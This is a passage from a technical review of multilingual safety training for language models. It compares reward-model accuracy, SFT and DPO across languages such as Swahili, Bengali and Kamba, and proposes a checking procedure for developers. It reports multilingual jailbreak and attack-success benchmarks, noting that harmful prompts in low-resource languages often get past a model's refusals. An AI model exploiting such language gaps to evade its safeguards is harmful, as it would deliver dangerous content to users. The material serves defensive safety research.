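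Even the best model trained in the paper refused only one harmful request in six in the high-resource languages. Most of its answers were irrelevant, which the paper attributes to training data that covered only safety. The harmful rates therefore describe a minority of the answers. The paper doesn't give the number of test prompts. The margin of error on the rise from 70.6% to 78.0% in the low-resource languages would be about 11 points with 100 prompts per language and about 5 points with 500.

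Llama 2 also dates from 2023 and was trained mostly on English text, so a current multilingual model would be a much better starting point. The result is still a good reason to check a reward model before training with it, but it does not predict well what reinforcement learning would achieve today.

### The arithmetic of a weak reward model

The reward model chose the better answer in 63.3% of pairs in the high-resource languages and 49.4% in the low-resource ones. An extra training technique raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%.

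To see what this means for training, suppose that a reward model orders a pair of answers correctly with probability $a$. A correct order pushes the language model towards the safe answer, and a wrong order pushes it towards the harmful one. If every push has the same size, the net push towards safety is

$$a - (1-a) = 2a - 1$$

For the high-resource languages this is $2 \times 0.633 - 1 \approx 0.27$. Out of 1,000 pairs, 633 push the model in the right direction and 367 in the wrong direction, for a net of 266 in the right direction. For the low-resource languages it is −0.01, so the correct and incorrect pushes almost cancel out.

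This explains why reinforcement learning did not help in Hausa or Igbo, but not why it made things worse. A net push of zero should leave the SFT model roughly where it was, and a net push of 0.27 should have helped in Spanish. One possible reason is that the pairs used to measure accuracy differed from what the model wrote during training. Most of the answers it wrote were irrelevant, and a reward model that has learned to compare refusals with harmful answers may score irrelevant text almost arbitrarily. PPO may also have been badly tuned.

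The paper attributes the reward model's failure to a lack of low-resource text in pretraining. As evidence, it reports results from applying the same SFT to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on many languages. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both the low-resource and the high-resource languages. This suggests that the extra pretraining helped a little in general, but it doesn't show that missing text caused the gap between the two groups of languages.

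Poor translation could also explain part of the 49.4%. If NLLB turned both a refusal and burglary instructions into broken Kamba, even a Kamba speaker might not be able to tell which was safe.

### English-only training

No published study seems to have run the most direct test of whether a reward model's training on harmlessness transfers to another language. In that test, a reward model trained only on English safety comparisons would score answers in another language during the language model's training, and judges would count harmful answers before and after. The nearest result comes from comparison runs in *The Language Barrier*, in which the model was trained on English alone or Kamba alone and tested in all ten languages. The figures are harmful rates, with averages calculated from the results for each language.

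| Training | English | Other four high-resource languages | Kamba | All five low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 86% | 75.3% | 74% | 80.4% |
| English SFT | 43% | 71.3% | 76% | 79.6% |
| English RLHF | 60% | 70.3% | 83% | 79.2% |
| Kamba SFT | 79% | 73.8% | 75% | 81.0% |
| Kamba RLHF | 82% | 72.8% | 78% | 80.8% |

English RLHF reduced harmful answers substantially in English, slightly in the other high-resource languages, and hardly at all in the low-resource ones. This tests whether a model trained in English behaves better in other languages. It doesn't show how well the English reward model would score Hausa answers, because the reward model scored none during training.

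The English column also weakens the paper's diagnosis. The harmful rate was 43% after SFT and 60% after RLHF, although this run needed no translated comparisons and English is Llama 2's strongest language. Something other than poor understanding of the target language must have made RLHF less effective than SFT in English. A developer who sees a similar pattern should get the method working in English before looking for problems in Swahili.

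Training in Kamba showed no sign of helping, even in Kamba itself, where the harmful rate rose from 74% to 78% after RLHF. The following rate was below a third, so the increase could easily be chance.

### Newer reward models in widely used languages

For languages with plenty of text, accuracy is now far above 63%. Hong and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on data that included safety comparisons, then tested the models on translated safety pairs. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the reward model built on Llama 3.2 and the second is for the one built on Qwen2.5.

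| Language of the safety pairs | Reward model trained in that language | Reward model trained in English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 88.0% / 84.8% | 89.3% / 88.3% |
| Italian | 88.5% / 85.7% | 88.7% / 88.4% |
| Korean | 80.9% / 80.9% | 84.3% / 85.4% |
| Chinese | 81.2% / 81.8% | 82.6% / 84.3% |

The English reward model was more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.5 percentage points. Its lowest accuracy, 82.6% in Chinese, gives a net push of 0.65 by the formula above. These results are encouraging for someone who has English preference data on safety and wants to train a model in Spanish or Korean. But the paper's training experiment measured only general answer quality, not harmlessness.

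*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translates a standard English test of reward models into 23 languages, with 736 safety pairs in each. For the ten best models, safety accuracy fell by an average of 6 points outside English. The largest drop for a single model was 11.7 points, and one model improved by 2.9. The paper reports safety only as an average over languages, so a large drop in one language could go unnoticed.

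The benchmark also has no low-resource languages by its own classification. Zhang and colleagues report that the newer reward model they used for *CroCo* beats the original paper's models on this benchmark, which is useful evidence about its performance in Dutch or French but not in Swahili.

Zhou and colleagues used this benchmark to measure how reward scores shift between languages. They describe its translations as professional, whereas Gureja and colleagues say they used Google Translate and then had people check and filter the results. Replacing Google's translations with those of a weaker open system lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, but translation quality could matter more in a language like Kamba, for which translation systems are much worse.

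Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish checked a sample of the benchmark and initially agreed with its labels in 80% to 87% of cases. Most disagreements came from annotators who preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The team treated these as annotation errors, talked to the annotators and updated the labels. After this and further filtering, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%. The final figure therefore depends partly on telling annotators what the test is supposed to measure. A developer who collects judgements in Swahili should explain the rule for judging harm before annotators start, and keep a record of their first answers.

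### Swahili, Basque and smaller languages

*MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 reward models and language-model judges on safety pairs in ten languages, with about 90 pairs per language. Two of the reward models were Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B, and URM, a further-trained version from the same family.

| Language | Skywork accuracy | Skywork net push | URM accuracy | URM net push |
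|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.3% | 0.83 | 78.3% | 0.57 |
| Italian | 90.0% | 0.80 | 76.7% | 0.53 |
| Vietnamese | 88.9% | 0.78 | 73.3% | 0.47 |
| Korean | 87.1% | 0.74 | 61.3% | 0.23 |
| Galician | 86.5% | 0.73 | 77.5% | 0.55 |
| Arabic | 82.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% | 0.33 |
| Japanese | 82.4% | 0.65 | 65.9% | 0.32 |
| Thai | 78.0% | 0.56 | 58.2% | 0.16 |
| Swahili | 65.6% | 0.31 | 40.9% | −0.18 |
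| Basque | 64.5% | 0.29 | 43.0% | −0.14 |

Skywork was the most accurate of the 12 reward models on safety, but it got a third of the Swahili pairs wrong. URM scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one in more than half of the Swahili pairs. With 93 Swahili pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so Skywork probably did better than chance and URM may have performed at chance level. Galician is also low-resource, but it closely resembles Portuguese and Spanish, which probably explains why both models did well in it.

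Even these figures may overstate how well the reward models recognise harm. Google translated the harmful answers from English, while GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals directly in each language. Son and colleagues found the refusals more fluent, and argue that this makes them the better choice for both fluency and safety. But a reward model could pick the refusals for their fluency alone, without recognising the harm in the other answers. The preference pairs for Aya 23 had the same weakness.

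Most of the other models preferred harmful answers even in English. The reward model FsfairX chose the safe answer in only 22.8% of English pairs and 7.5% of Swahili ones, for a net push of −0.85 in Swahili. It evidently distinguished the two kinds of answer, but gave the higher score to the one that complied. GPT-4, used as a judge, chose the safe answer in 51.6% of English pairs. Son and colleagues suggest that the deliberately deceptive prompts caused this result. The judging instructions may also have contributed. A version that Gureja and colleagues adapted from the same software lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail as factors to consider, but does not mention harm.

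A reward model trained for general quality can therefore work against harmlessness in any language. Tülu 2.5, another reward model in the test, chose the safe answer in 15.2% of English pairs and 80.2% of Thai ones. It may simply have given GPT-4o-mini's Thai higher scores than Google's, since it seems unlikely that it recognised harm better in Thai.

Ghosal and colleagues tested the same Skywork reward model in four Indian languages with less text available (Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia). They translated pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and corrected the translations by hand. They also tried a remedy, RELIC, that leaves the reward model unchanged. A separate search model selects examples of good and bad answers from related languages with more text, such as Hindi and Bengali, and these are added to the reward model's input before it scores the new answer.

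| Language | Skywork 8B alone | With RELIC | A 3B reward model alone | With RELIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3% | 64.3% | 53.2% | 62.7% |
| Santali | 43.8% | 67.9% | 51.9% | 65.5% |
| Manipuri | 47.9% | 62.8% | 53.7% | 59.9% |
| Odia | 62.5% | 77.7% | 52.3% | 69.9% |

Without RELIC, every result except Skywork's in Odia is close to or below chance. On translated HH-RLHF pairs, however, Skywork scored 61.0% in Santali and only 50.1% in Odia, almost the reverse of its results here. A reward model's accuracy on one set of pairs can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even in the same language.

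RELIC's gains are large, but its search model needs labelled good and bad answers in the target language to learn which examples to pick. It also picks separate examples for each of the two answers, so some of the improvement may come from the search model itself learning to recognise good answers. The improvement would still be useful to a developer. Ghosal and colleagues measured only accuracy and did not train a language model with the improved scores.

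Safety classifiers, which label a single answer as safe or unsafe, have similar trouble. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two of them with human labels on answers to 50 harmful prompts per language. Qwen Guard agreed with the human labels on 100% of answers in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. Gemma Guard agreed on 64% in Swahili. These figures are approximate because the human labellers read Korean translations of the answers. Replacing a reward model with a classifier might not solve the problem.

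So the near-random accuracy that *The Language Barrier* reported still holds for languages such as Bodo and Santali, but no longer for languages such as Spanish, Korean and Vietnamese, at least with a reward model that has learned about safety. Results for Swahili fall in between and depend heavily on the reward model.

### Why accuracy on pairs does not predict training success

The formula $2a-1$ treats all pushes as equal, but in reinforcement learning a larger score difference gives a larger push. Suppose a reward model scores the refusal 1 point higher in nine pairs out of ten, and the burglary directions 12 points higher in the tenth. Its accuracy is 90% and $2a-1$ is 0.8, but the average score difference is

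$$\frac{9 \times 1 - 12}{10} = -0.3$$

RLOO with two samples per prompt would, on average, push the model towards the directions. The formula fits DPO better when a reward model has labelled the pairs, because DPO uses only which response in each pair ranks higher and gives every pair the same weight at the start of training.

A reward model can order every pair correctly and still do little to increase refusals if its score differences are small. In the earlier example, a model that refused 20% of the time could reach 65% if refusals scored 2 points higher and $\beta$ was 1. With a difference of half a point, it could reach at most 29%. Son and colleagues found that the score gap between good and bad answers tends to be smaller in languages with less text. Their answers came from reading tests in 122 languages, with some left intact and others partly scrambled, so the finding concerns coherence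 and still needs checking for harm.

The same answer can also score very differently in two languages. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the question was "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" Skywork correctly ranked an answer that challenged the premise above one that accepted it, in both English and Ukrainian. But the answer that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. A test that only compares answers in the same language would miss this 8-point difference, which could matter a great deal if the model being trained switches languages.

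The test pairs are also fixed, while the language model's answers change as it trains. A reward model may rank the test pairs well and still overrate some unusual kind of answer that the language model starts producing later. This is one explanation for why the largest Aya 23 run got worse halfway through.

There is limited evidence on whether more accurate reward models lead to better downstream results. The most accurate reward model in Wu and colleagues' experiments did not come from the best source language, and Gureja and colleagues cite English research in which better reward models did not always lead to better results with PPO. Son and colleagues found a strong relationship between accuracy on their benchmark and success in best-of-32 selection ($R^2 = 0.85$), and almost none for two other benchmarks. But they compared only five reward models and used only mathematics problems.

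### A checking procedure

A developer can find most of these problems before paying for a full training run:

1. **Build translated pairs.** Take harmful English prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe answer, and translate both answers in the same way. Score the English originals too. If accuracy is low in both languages, the reward model is unsuitable for safety in general. If it is high in English and low in Swahili, either the translation or the reward model's Swahili is at fault, and a Swahili speaker who reads the pairs can usually tell which.
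2. **Build native pairs.** Have Swahili speakers write harmful prompts, including ones about local matters, and both answers to each. For toxic language, existing material may help. *mR3* (2025), which develops multilingual reward models, tests them on a collection called RTP-LX, with over 1,000 human-translated toxic prompts and answers per language in 38 languages.
3. **Add the model's own answers.** Sample several answers per prompt from the model that is to be trained, and have native speakers label them safe, unsafe or invalid. Include pairs of a refusal and an invalid answer, since a weak model will produce many of the latter. Also include the same refusal in Swahili and in English, to see whether the reward model favours one language.
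4. **Report accuracy for each language and each set of pairs.** For $n$ independent pairs, the margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. At 65% accuracy it is 9 points with 100 pairs and 5 points with 400. Report the average score difference as well, and read the pairs with the largest errors.
5. **Test harmless prompts on which a refusal should lose.** One might be *Nimepoteza ufunguo. Nitaingiaje nyumbani kwangu?* ("I've lost my key. How will I get into my house?"). *M-RewardBench* has an Indonesian example that asks for the best way to crush an opponent at chess. A reward model that always favours refusals would score 100% on the harmful prompts and 0% on these, so the two results should never be averaged into one.
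6. **Check for length.** Split the pairs by whether the safe answer is longer or shorter than the unsafe one. If safe answers are longer in 80% of pairs, a reward model that always picks the longer answer will score 80% without recognising any harm. Its accuracy would be 100% in one group and 0% in the other. Where possible, include short refusals and detailed harmful answers in the test, along with the opposite combination.

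If the 95% interval for Swahili includes 50%, there is little reason to train with that reward model. If the results are good, the next step is a short pilot in Swahili, with separate counts of safe, unsafe and invalid answers at every checkpoint. The pilot should include the SFT model as a baseline, because the training in *The Language Barrier* would have looked modestly successful if *The Language Barrier* had compared its final model only with the base model.

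## Comparing preference pairs with supervised refusals

Neither SFT on refusals nor DPO on preference pairs needs a reward model, so both are useful for training a model to refuse in languages such as Swahili, where reward models are unreliable. DPO's data cost more because every prompt needs a second answer. Qin and colleagues put the cost of having GPT-4o write their training data at $650 for SFT and $1,200 for preference methods.

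*The Language Barrier* found SFT safer than RLHF, but its RLHF relied on a reward model that was close to random in half of the languages. Three other studies trained the same models with SFT and with DPO and counted harmful answers in several languages, and neither method consistently produced fewer.

### Preference pairs for Aya 23

Aakanksha and colleagues started from Aya 23 8B, the model that Dang and colleagues also used. They worked in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic, the six languages that the model shares with the Aya Red-teaming prompts. They built the safety pairs in four steps:

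1. They took 100 harmful prompts per language that native speakers had written, 50 global and 50 local.
2. Command R+ rephrased these prompts to produce many more.
3. Command R+ and the 35-billion-parameter version of Aya 23 each answered every prompt.
4. GPT-4 chose the better of the two answers.

This produced 5,457 safety pairs. The team also made 60,000 general pairs from 10,000 English examples in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They translated the prompts and preferred answers, had Command R+ write a second answer directly in each language, and again used GPT-4 to choose between the two answers.

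Three training mixtures contained 0%, 15% and 100% safety data. The 15% mixture had 35,457 pairs, which matches all the safety pairs plus 30,000 general ones. The main results come from this mixture, which is meant to resemble how companies train real products. *LASA* (2026) also mixes UltraFeedback with safety data for its SFT and DPO baselines, which it trains in English, Chinese and Korean.

"SFT" in this study means training on the answers that GPT-4 preferred, about 85% of which responded to ordinary requests. For a harmful prompt, the preferred answer was the better of two and not necessarily a refusal. The study therefore compares ways of using preference data and does not test supervised refusals alone.

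The table shows results for the 15% mixture, including the share of answers to the original Aya Red-teaming prompts that GPT-4 and native speakers each judged harmful. GPT-4 also compared each trained model with the untrained one on 200 ordinary instructions per language. The translation scores (spBLEU) measure overlap with a reference translation, and higher is better.

| Model | Harmful, GPT-4 | Harmful, native speakers | Wins | Losses | Translation from English | Translation into English |
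|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Aya 23 8B | 30.8% | 56.7% | – | – | 32.3 | 37.8 |
| SFT | 11.2% | 25.6% | 67.4% | 27.0% | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| DPO alone | 22.3% | 38.3% | 48.0% | 39.2% | 31.5 | 33.7 |
| DPO after SFT | 14.4% | 30.5% | 71.0% | 26.1% | 25.7 | 29.5 |

SFT gave the fewest harmful answers, and DPO after SFT won the most comparisons on ordinary instructions, but both leads are about the size of their margins of error. The difference in the rate of harmful answers is 4.9 points, with a margin of error of 4 to 5 points because native speakers judged 100 or 200 answers per language (the paper's description could mean either). The difference in win rates is 3.6 points. The evidence that both methods beat DPO alone is much stronger.

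The two best models could answer the same prompt differently. When asked how to perform seppuku, a form of ritual suicide, the SFT model declined and listed crisis lines, while the model with DPO after SFT explained the history of the practice before listing them. A judge might prefer the second answer for helpfulness but not for harmlessness.

The model trained with SFT and then DPO scored about a fifth lower on translation than the untrained model, in both directions. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest this happened because the training data contained no translation examples. DPO alone kept more of the original scores. Its win rate was 48.0%, almost 9 points above its loss rate, which is close to the 11-point margin in Dang and colleagues' largest DPO run on the same model.

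The paper says that GPT-4 and the native speakers agreed well, with matching labels on 66.8% of the untrained model's answers and 81.8% of the SFT model's. But the disagreements went mostly one way. Let $h$ be the share of answers that only the native speakers called harmful and $g$ the share that only GPT-4 did. If both rates describe the same answers, then for the untrained model

$$h - g = 56.7 - 30.8 = 25.9, \qquad h + g = 100 - 66.8 = 33.2$$

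so $h$ is about 29.6% and $g$ about 3.7%. GPT-4 missed roughly half of the answers that native speakers considered harmful. By the same calculation, it missed almost two thirds of the SFT model's harmful answers. This makes training look more effective than it was, with a reduction of 64% for SFT according to GPT-4 and 55% according to native speakers. The two still ranked all four models in the same order.

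### Results by language and type of harm

The table gives GPT-4's harmful shares on the English test prompts and their translations into the other five languages.

| Model | English | Hindi | Arabic | French | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.2% | 26.9% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.5% | 28.5% |
| SFT | 11.5% | 14.2% | 12.9% | 15.5% | 15.6% | 12.0% |
| DPO alone | 26.2% | 20.7% | 20.4% | 21.5% | 24.4% | 21.0% |
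| DPO after SFT | 11.6% | 15.5% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 15.1% | 12.0% |

All three methods helped in every language. Before this training, Aya 23 was least safe in English, which is unusual. It had not yet gone through preference training, so it lacked the strong English refusals most chat models have.

On the prompts that native speakers had written in each language, the reduction in harmful answers was 79.0% in Arabic, 72.4% in Hindi and only 32.1% in French. (The paper's introduction gives the smallest reduction as 37%.) The results on translated prompts don't support Aakanksha and colleagues' suggestion that training may help most in languages that were underrepresented in the base model's data. On those prompts, DPO after SFT reduced harmful answers by 69% in English but only 43% in Hindi, about the same as in French. The large gain on the prompts originally written in Hindi may therefore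 reflect the content of those prompts.

The team also trained separate models on only global or only local harms. The figures below show the share of responses to the original prompts that GPT-4 judged harmful. The rates before training are calculated from the reductions the paper reports.

| Safety prompts in training | Method | Harmful on local prompts | Harmful on global prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
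| None (untrained) | – | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global | SFT | 11.4% | 12.7% |
| Global | DPO after SFT | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local | SFT | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| Local | DPO after SFT | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | SFT | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Both | DPO after SFT | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on one type of harm clearly reduced the other. Surprisingly, training on local prompts alone reduced global harms more than training on global prompts did. Aakanksha and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns something shared by both types, and say the difference needs more research. Each result comes from a single training run, and GPT-4 may have missed much of the local harm, since it rated the untrained model as safer on local prompts than on global ones.

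SFT alone also loses its lead over DPO after SFT in this table. The two methods are nearly tied when training includes both types of harm, and DPO after SFT has the lower rate in all four comparisons where training includes only one type. The finding that SFT was slightly safer therefore depends on the training mixture.

Averages across languages can hide a weak result in one of them, as they do for French. In another set of runs, training on global prompts alone reduced harmful answers to local prompts by only 6.3% in French, compared with at least 51% in each of the other five languages. Adding local prompts to the training data increased the French reduction to 44.6%. A developer therefore can't assume that training on harms known everywhere will cover local harms in every language.

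### Two later comparisons on MultiJail

*MPO* and Qin et al. both proposed new training methods and included SFT and DPO as baselines. In both studies, DPO started directly from a finished chat model, so it corresponds to "DPO alone" above. Both used GPT-4o as the judge and counted invalid answers as failures.

*MPO* used 100 training prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. For each prompt, the model to be trained wrote a refusal in English, which became the chosen answer. The rejected answer was the unsafe one already in the dataset. Machine translation into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili brought the total to 700 pairs. SFT used only the chosen answers, so it directly tests supervised refusals.

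The table gives average attack success rates. The MultiJail average covers six languages, and the AdvBench-X average covers seven. AdvBench-X consists of blunt instructions to do something harmful.

| Model | MultiJail, untrained | SFT | DPO | AdvBench-X, untrained | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.91% | 22.28% | 14.65% | 20.86% | 8.31% | 5.40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.95% | 10.11% | 10.64% | 3.71% | 2.72% | 2.72% |
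| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.62% | 35.24% | 36.03% | 25.26% | 23.48% | 23.89% |

DPO was clearly better than SFT for Llama 3.1. It was also better on a third test, which mixes several languages in one prompt, with 5.71% against 13.65% for SFT (lower is better). For Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, the two methods barely differed, and neither was much better than the untrained model.

Llama 3.1's average obscures how little training changed its Swahili results on MultiJail. The Swahili rate was 37.78% before training, 39.37% after SFT and 37.14% after DPO, although one seventh of the training pairs were in Swahili. On AdvBench-X, the Swahili rate fell from 48.56% to 17.27% with SFT and 18.23% with DPO. A developer who used only one of these tests would have reached a different conclusion about whether 100 translated pairs work in Swahili, depending on which test they chose.

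Qin and colleagues could draw on up to 11,200 XSafety prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a safe answer and a deliberately unsafe one in the prompt's language. Its instructions for the safe answer were to refuse if the prompt was harmful. The averages below cover ten languages, six of which were not in the training data.

| Model | MultiJail, untrained | SFT | DPO | PKU-SafeRLHF, untrained | SFT | DPO |
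|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.21% | 8.48% | 8.44% | 15.82% | 5.24% | 8.62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21.68% | 17.08% | 19.53% | 22.08% | 19.00% | 18.90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.26% | 15.59% | 14.13% | 19.70% | 15.32% | 14.12% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.03% | 26.03% | 18.70% | 21.88% | 26.62% | 19.44% |

Differences of up to about 2 points between SFT and DPO could be due to chance, even if all 3,150 MultiJail answers behind each average were independent. Only two leads are larger, a small one for SFT with Qwen-3-8B and a large one for DPO with Llama 2.

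One or two languages determine the outcome of most of these comparisons. Llama 2's average MultiJail rate rose after SFT, even though the rate fell in eight languages. The increase came from Thai (51.43% to 95.87%) and Swahili (32.06% to 94.92%), neither of which was in the training data. In Bengali, which was in the training data, the rate fell from 49.52% to 12.38%. With Qwen-3-8B, SFT did better than DPO in eight of the ten languages, but it raised the Javanese rate from 19.68% to 35.87%.

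Llama 3 shows the reverse. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SFT's lead of 3.4 points comes entirely from Swahili, where the rate was 33.6% after SFT and 68.2% after DPO. The rate averaged about 2% across the other nine languages after either method. So both methods can fail badly in a low-resource language that the training data omit. SFT also damaged Llama 3's general abilities far more than DPO did.

### Why the ranking changes

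No study has varied one factor at a time, so the following explanations are inferences from differences between the three.

**How different the two answers are.** In *MPO* and Qin and colleagues' study, each pair had one safe answer, such as a refusal, and one deliberately unsafe answer. Aakanksha and colleagues paired ordinary answers from two assistants and did not require either to be unsafe. When they ran SFT on an answer picked at random from each pair, harmful answers to the translated prompts fell from 31.3% to 21.0%, slightly lower than the 22.4% reached with DPO alone. Training on random answers would hardly have made the model safer unless many of the rejected answers were also safe. Part of the DPO training would then have made safe answers less likely.

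The general pairs may have weakened DPO further. Like the pairs Dang and colleagues built, each contained a translated answer and an untranslated one, so DPO could again have trained the model to avoid translated text.

Llama 3.1, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 had extensive safety training in English before these experiments, while Aya 23 had no preference training. DPO may work well alone when a model has already learned to refuse and only has to do so in more languages. The abliterated 8B Llama model of Krasnodębska and colleagues fits this explanation. DPO alone made it safer in low-resource languages than Meta's original model, which had an attack success rate of 18.5% in those languages. A model like Aya 23 may need SFT first to make refusals reasonably common.

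The loss functions suggest another reason. Suppose a Swahili refusal begins with *Siwezi* and the burglary directions begin with *Kwanza*. Let $z_S$ and $z_K$ be the raw scores that the model gives these two tokens before it converts scores into probabilities. With $\pi_S$ and $\pi_K$ for their probabilities, SFT pushes up the refusal's score in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_S}{\partial z_S} = 1 - \pi_S$$

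If the model already gives *Siwezi* a probability of 0.9, the push is only 0.1. DPO uses the difference between two log-probabilities, and at the first token this simplifies to

$$\log \pi_S - \log \pi_K = z_S - z_K$$

The preference loss pushes the score of *Siwezi* up and the score of *Kwanza* down, each with size 1, whatever their probabilities. A common weight multiplies both pushes and shrinks only as training widens the gap between the two answers.

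DPO thus keeps strengthening a refusal that is already likely, while SFT nearly stops doing so. In *MPO*, the model itself generated the chosen English refusals, so they were presumably already likely. SFT reduced Llama 3.1's English rate on MultiJail only from 14.60% to 12.70%, while DPO reduced it to 6.35%.

**The papers used very different learning rates**, which set how far each update moves the parameters. *MPO* searched the same range for every method, from $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, and made at most three passes through 700 examples. Aakanksha and colleagues used many more examples and a rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT, at least 30 times higher than in *MPO*, but only $5 \times 10^{-8}$ for DPO. Qin and colleagues searched up to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for both methods. SFT may have looked weak in *MPO*, and DPO alone may have looked weak on Aya 23, because in each case training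 had hardly changed the model.

Both MultiJail studies tested Qwen2.5 7B, so their results can be roughly compared. In Bengali, SFT reduced its rate from 73.0% to 64.8% with *MPO*'s 100 Bengali examples, and from 34.9% to 9.5% with Qin and colleagues' larger set. More training or better data could explain the bigger drop. *MPO* also tested between 100 and 400 pairs per language and found that adding pairs had diminishing returns and sometimes made the baselines worse. But its chart includes only preference methods, so SFT might still have benefited from more examples.

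**Translation errors.** *MPO* argues that preference methods are sensitive to noisy translations, and shows that the results of DPO and similar methods varied with the quality of the translation system. This comparison, too, leaves out SFT. DPO beat SFT on Llama 3.1 with machine-translated pairs, so noise does not always favour SFT. Both answers in each pair went through the same translator, so at least DPO could not use translationese to tell them apart.

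Changing the judge probably wouldn't reverse these rankings. On Qin and colleagues' PKU-SafeRLHF answers, SFT stayed ahead of DPO for Llama 3, by 2.3 points with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 3.4 points with GLM-5.2. For Qwen-3-8B, the two methods stayed within a point of each other with both judges.

Comparing rates between studies is much riskier. The untrained Qwen2.5 7B failed on 73.0% of the Bengali prompts in *MPO* and on 34.9% in Qin and colleagues' study. Both studies used the same prompts, judge and counting rule, so the 38-point gap must come from something else in the procedure, such as how the teams sampled or translated the answers. A developer should therefore compare SFT and DPO within one study, or preferably in a small experiment on the model they will use.

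Developers can also combine the two methods. Aakanksha and colleagues got a good balance from DPO after SFT, and *How I Aligned Your Model* used the same order to reduce the over-refusal that SFT had increased.

### When supervised refusals make a model less safe

SFT on safety data can fail even in a high-resource language. Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, trained small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models on English safety data alone or on English and Italian together. Most models were less safe in Italian than in English. The effect of SFT varied widely between models, and English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse. Adding Italian data did not reliably fix this, since bilingual SFT repeatedly did worse than other methods. Changing the instructions given to the model generally worked better.

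A more detailed study points to the training answers as a cause. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o1-mini answer about 28,000 XSafety prompts in ten languages. They then used SFT to train three smaller chat models on these answers, updating about 0.5% of the models' parameters. o1-mini looked like a good teacher because it gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of MultiJail prompts.

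All three models gave more unsafe answers after training. The table shows unsafe answers as a share of all answers, without counting invalid ones.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on all o1-mini answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Gemma's rate of unsafe answers rose by 16.6 points, and repeated runs gave an average of 19.7%. Llama 3's increase was not statistically significant, but the model gave fewer safe answers because more of its output was invalid. Training all of Gemma's parameters at a tenth of the original learning rate still left 19.8% of its answers unsafe. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

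Zhang and colleagues then used a language model to classify o1-mini's answers. It classed 57.2% as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which were safe but discussed something close to the harm. The boundary answers included careful replies to unsafe role-play, accounts of controversial history and multiple-choice questions about safe behaviour. For the burglary question, a boundary answer might explain which locks burglars defeat most easily and then advise the user to improve their own. SFT makes every token of such an answer more likely, including the part about defeating locks, and it has no rejected answer to show the model how much detail is too much.

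Training on simple refusals alone made Llama 3 and Qwen-3-8B safer than they were before training. Gemma still became less safe, but by 7 points instead of 16.6. This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters, though the team did not train on a random subset of the same size to rule out the effect of less data.

They also propose that training erased some of what the models had learned before, and call this the most significant cause of the rise in unsafe answers. Scores on English school mathematics problems fell from 70.4% to 62.6% for Llama 3 and from 92.1% to 87.5% for Qwen-3-8B. But the scores fell about as much after training on simple refusals, which made both models safer, so forgetting alone can't explain the rise.

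Before training, Qwen-3-8B gave invalid answers to 87% of prompts in Swahili, a language absent from the training data. This suggests that most of the Swahili failures Qin and colleagues recorded for the same model before training were also incoherent text. Training on o1-mini's answers made the model better at writing Swahili but not at refusing in it. The share of invalid answers fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of unsafe answers rose by a similar amount.

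Qin and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on answers to XSafety prompts and tested it on MultiJail with GPT-4o as the judge, but their SFT made the model much safer. The counting rule can't explain the disagreement, because their trained model failed on 8.48% of prompts even with invalid answers counted as failures, while Zhang and colleagues' model gave unsafe answers to 13.9%. The studies used different languages and training settings, but a likely cause is the instructions given to the teacher model. Qin and colleagues told GPT-4o to refuse harmful prompts, whereas Zhang and colleagues used whatever o1-mini wrote. A developer who collects Swahili refusals from a stronger model should explicitly ask it to refuse, and have a Swahili speaker check that the answers are refusals before training on them.

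## Using the model's own English behaviour as the safety signal

A chat model that answers the burglary question in Swahili will often refuse it in English. Its developer can then use the model's own English behaviour as the safety signal, and may not need a stronger teacher model or an outside reward model. Three recent methods train the model to behave in other languages as it does in English. They differ in what they take from English and in how much target-language text they need.

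| Method | What English supplies | What the developer needs in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| MPO (multilingual reward gap optimization) | How strongly the model favours the safe answer | The prompt and both answers, translated |
| MSD (multilingual self-distillation) | A frozen copy of the model that also reads the English prompt | The prompt, translated |
| Consistency loss | English preference pairs, and the model's representation of the English prompt | The prompt, translated |

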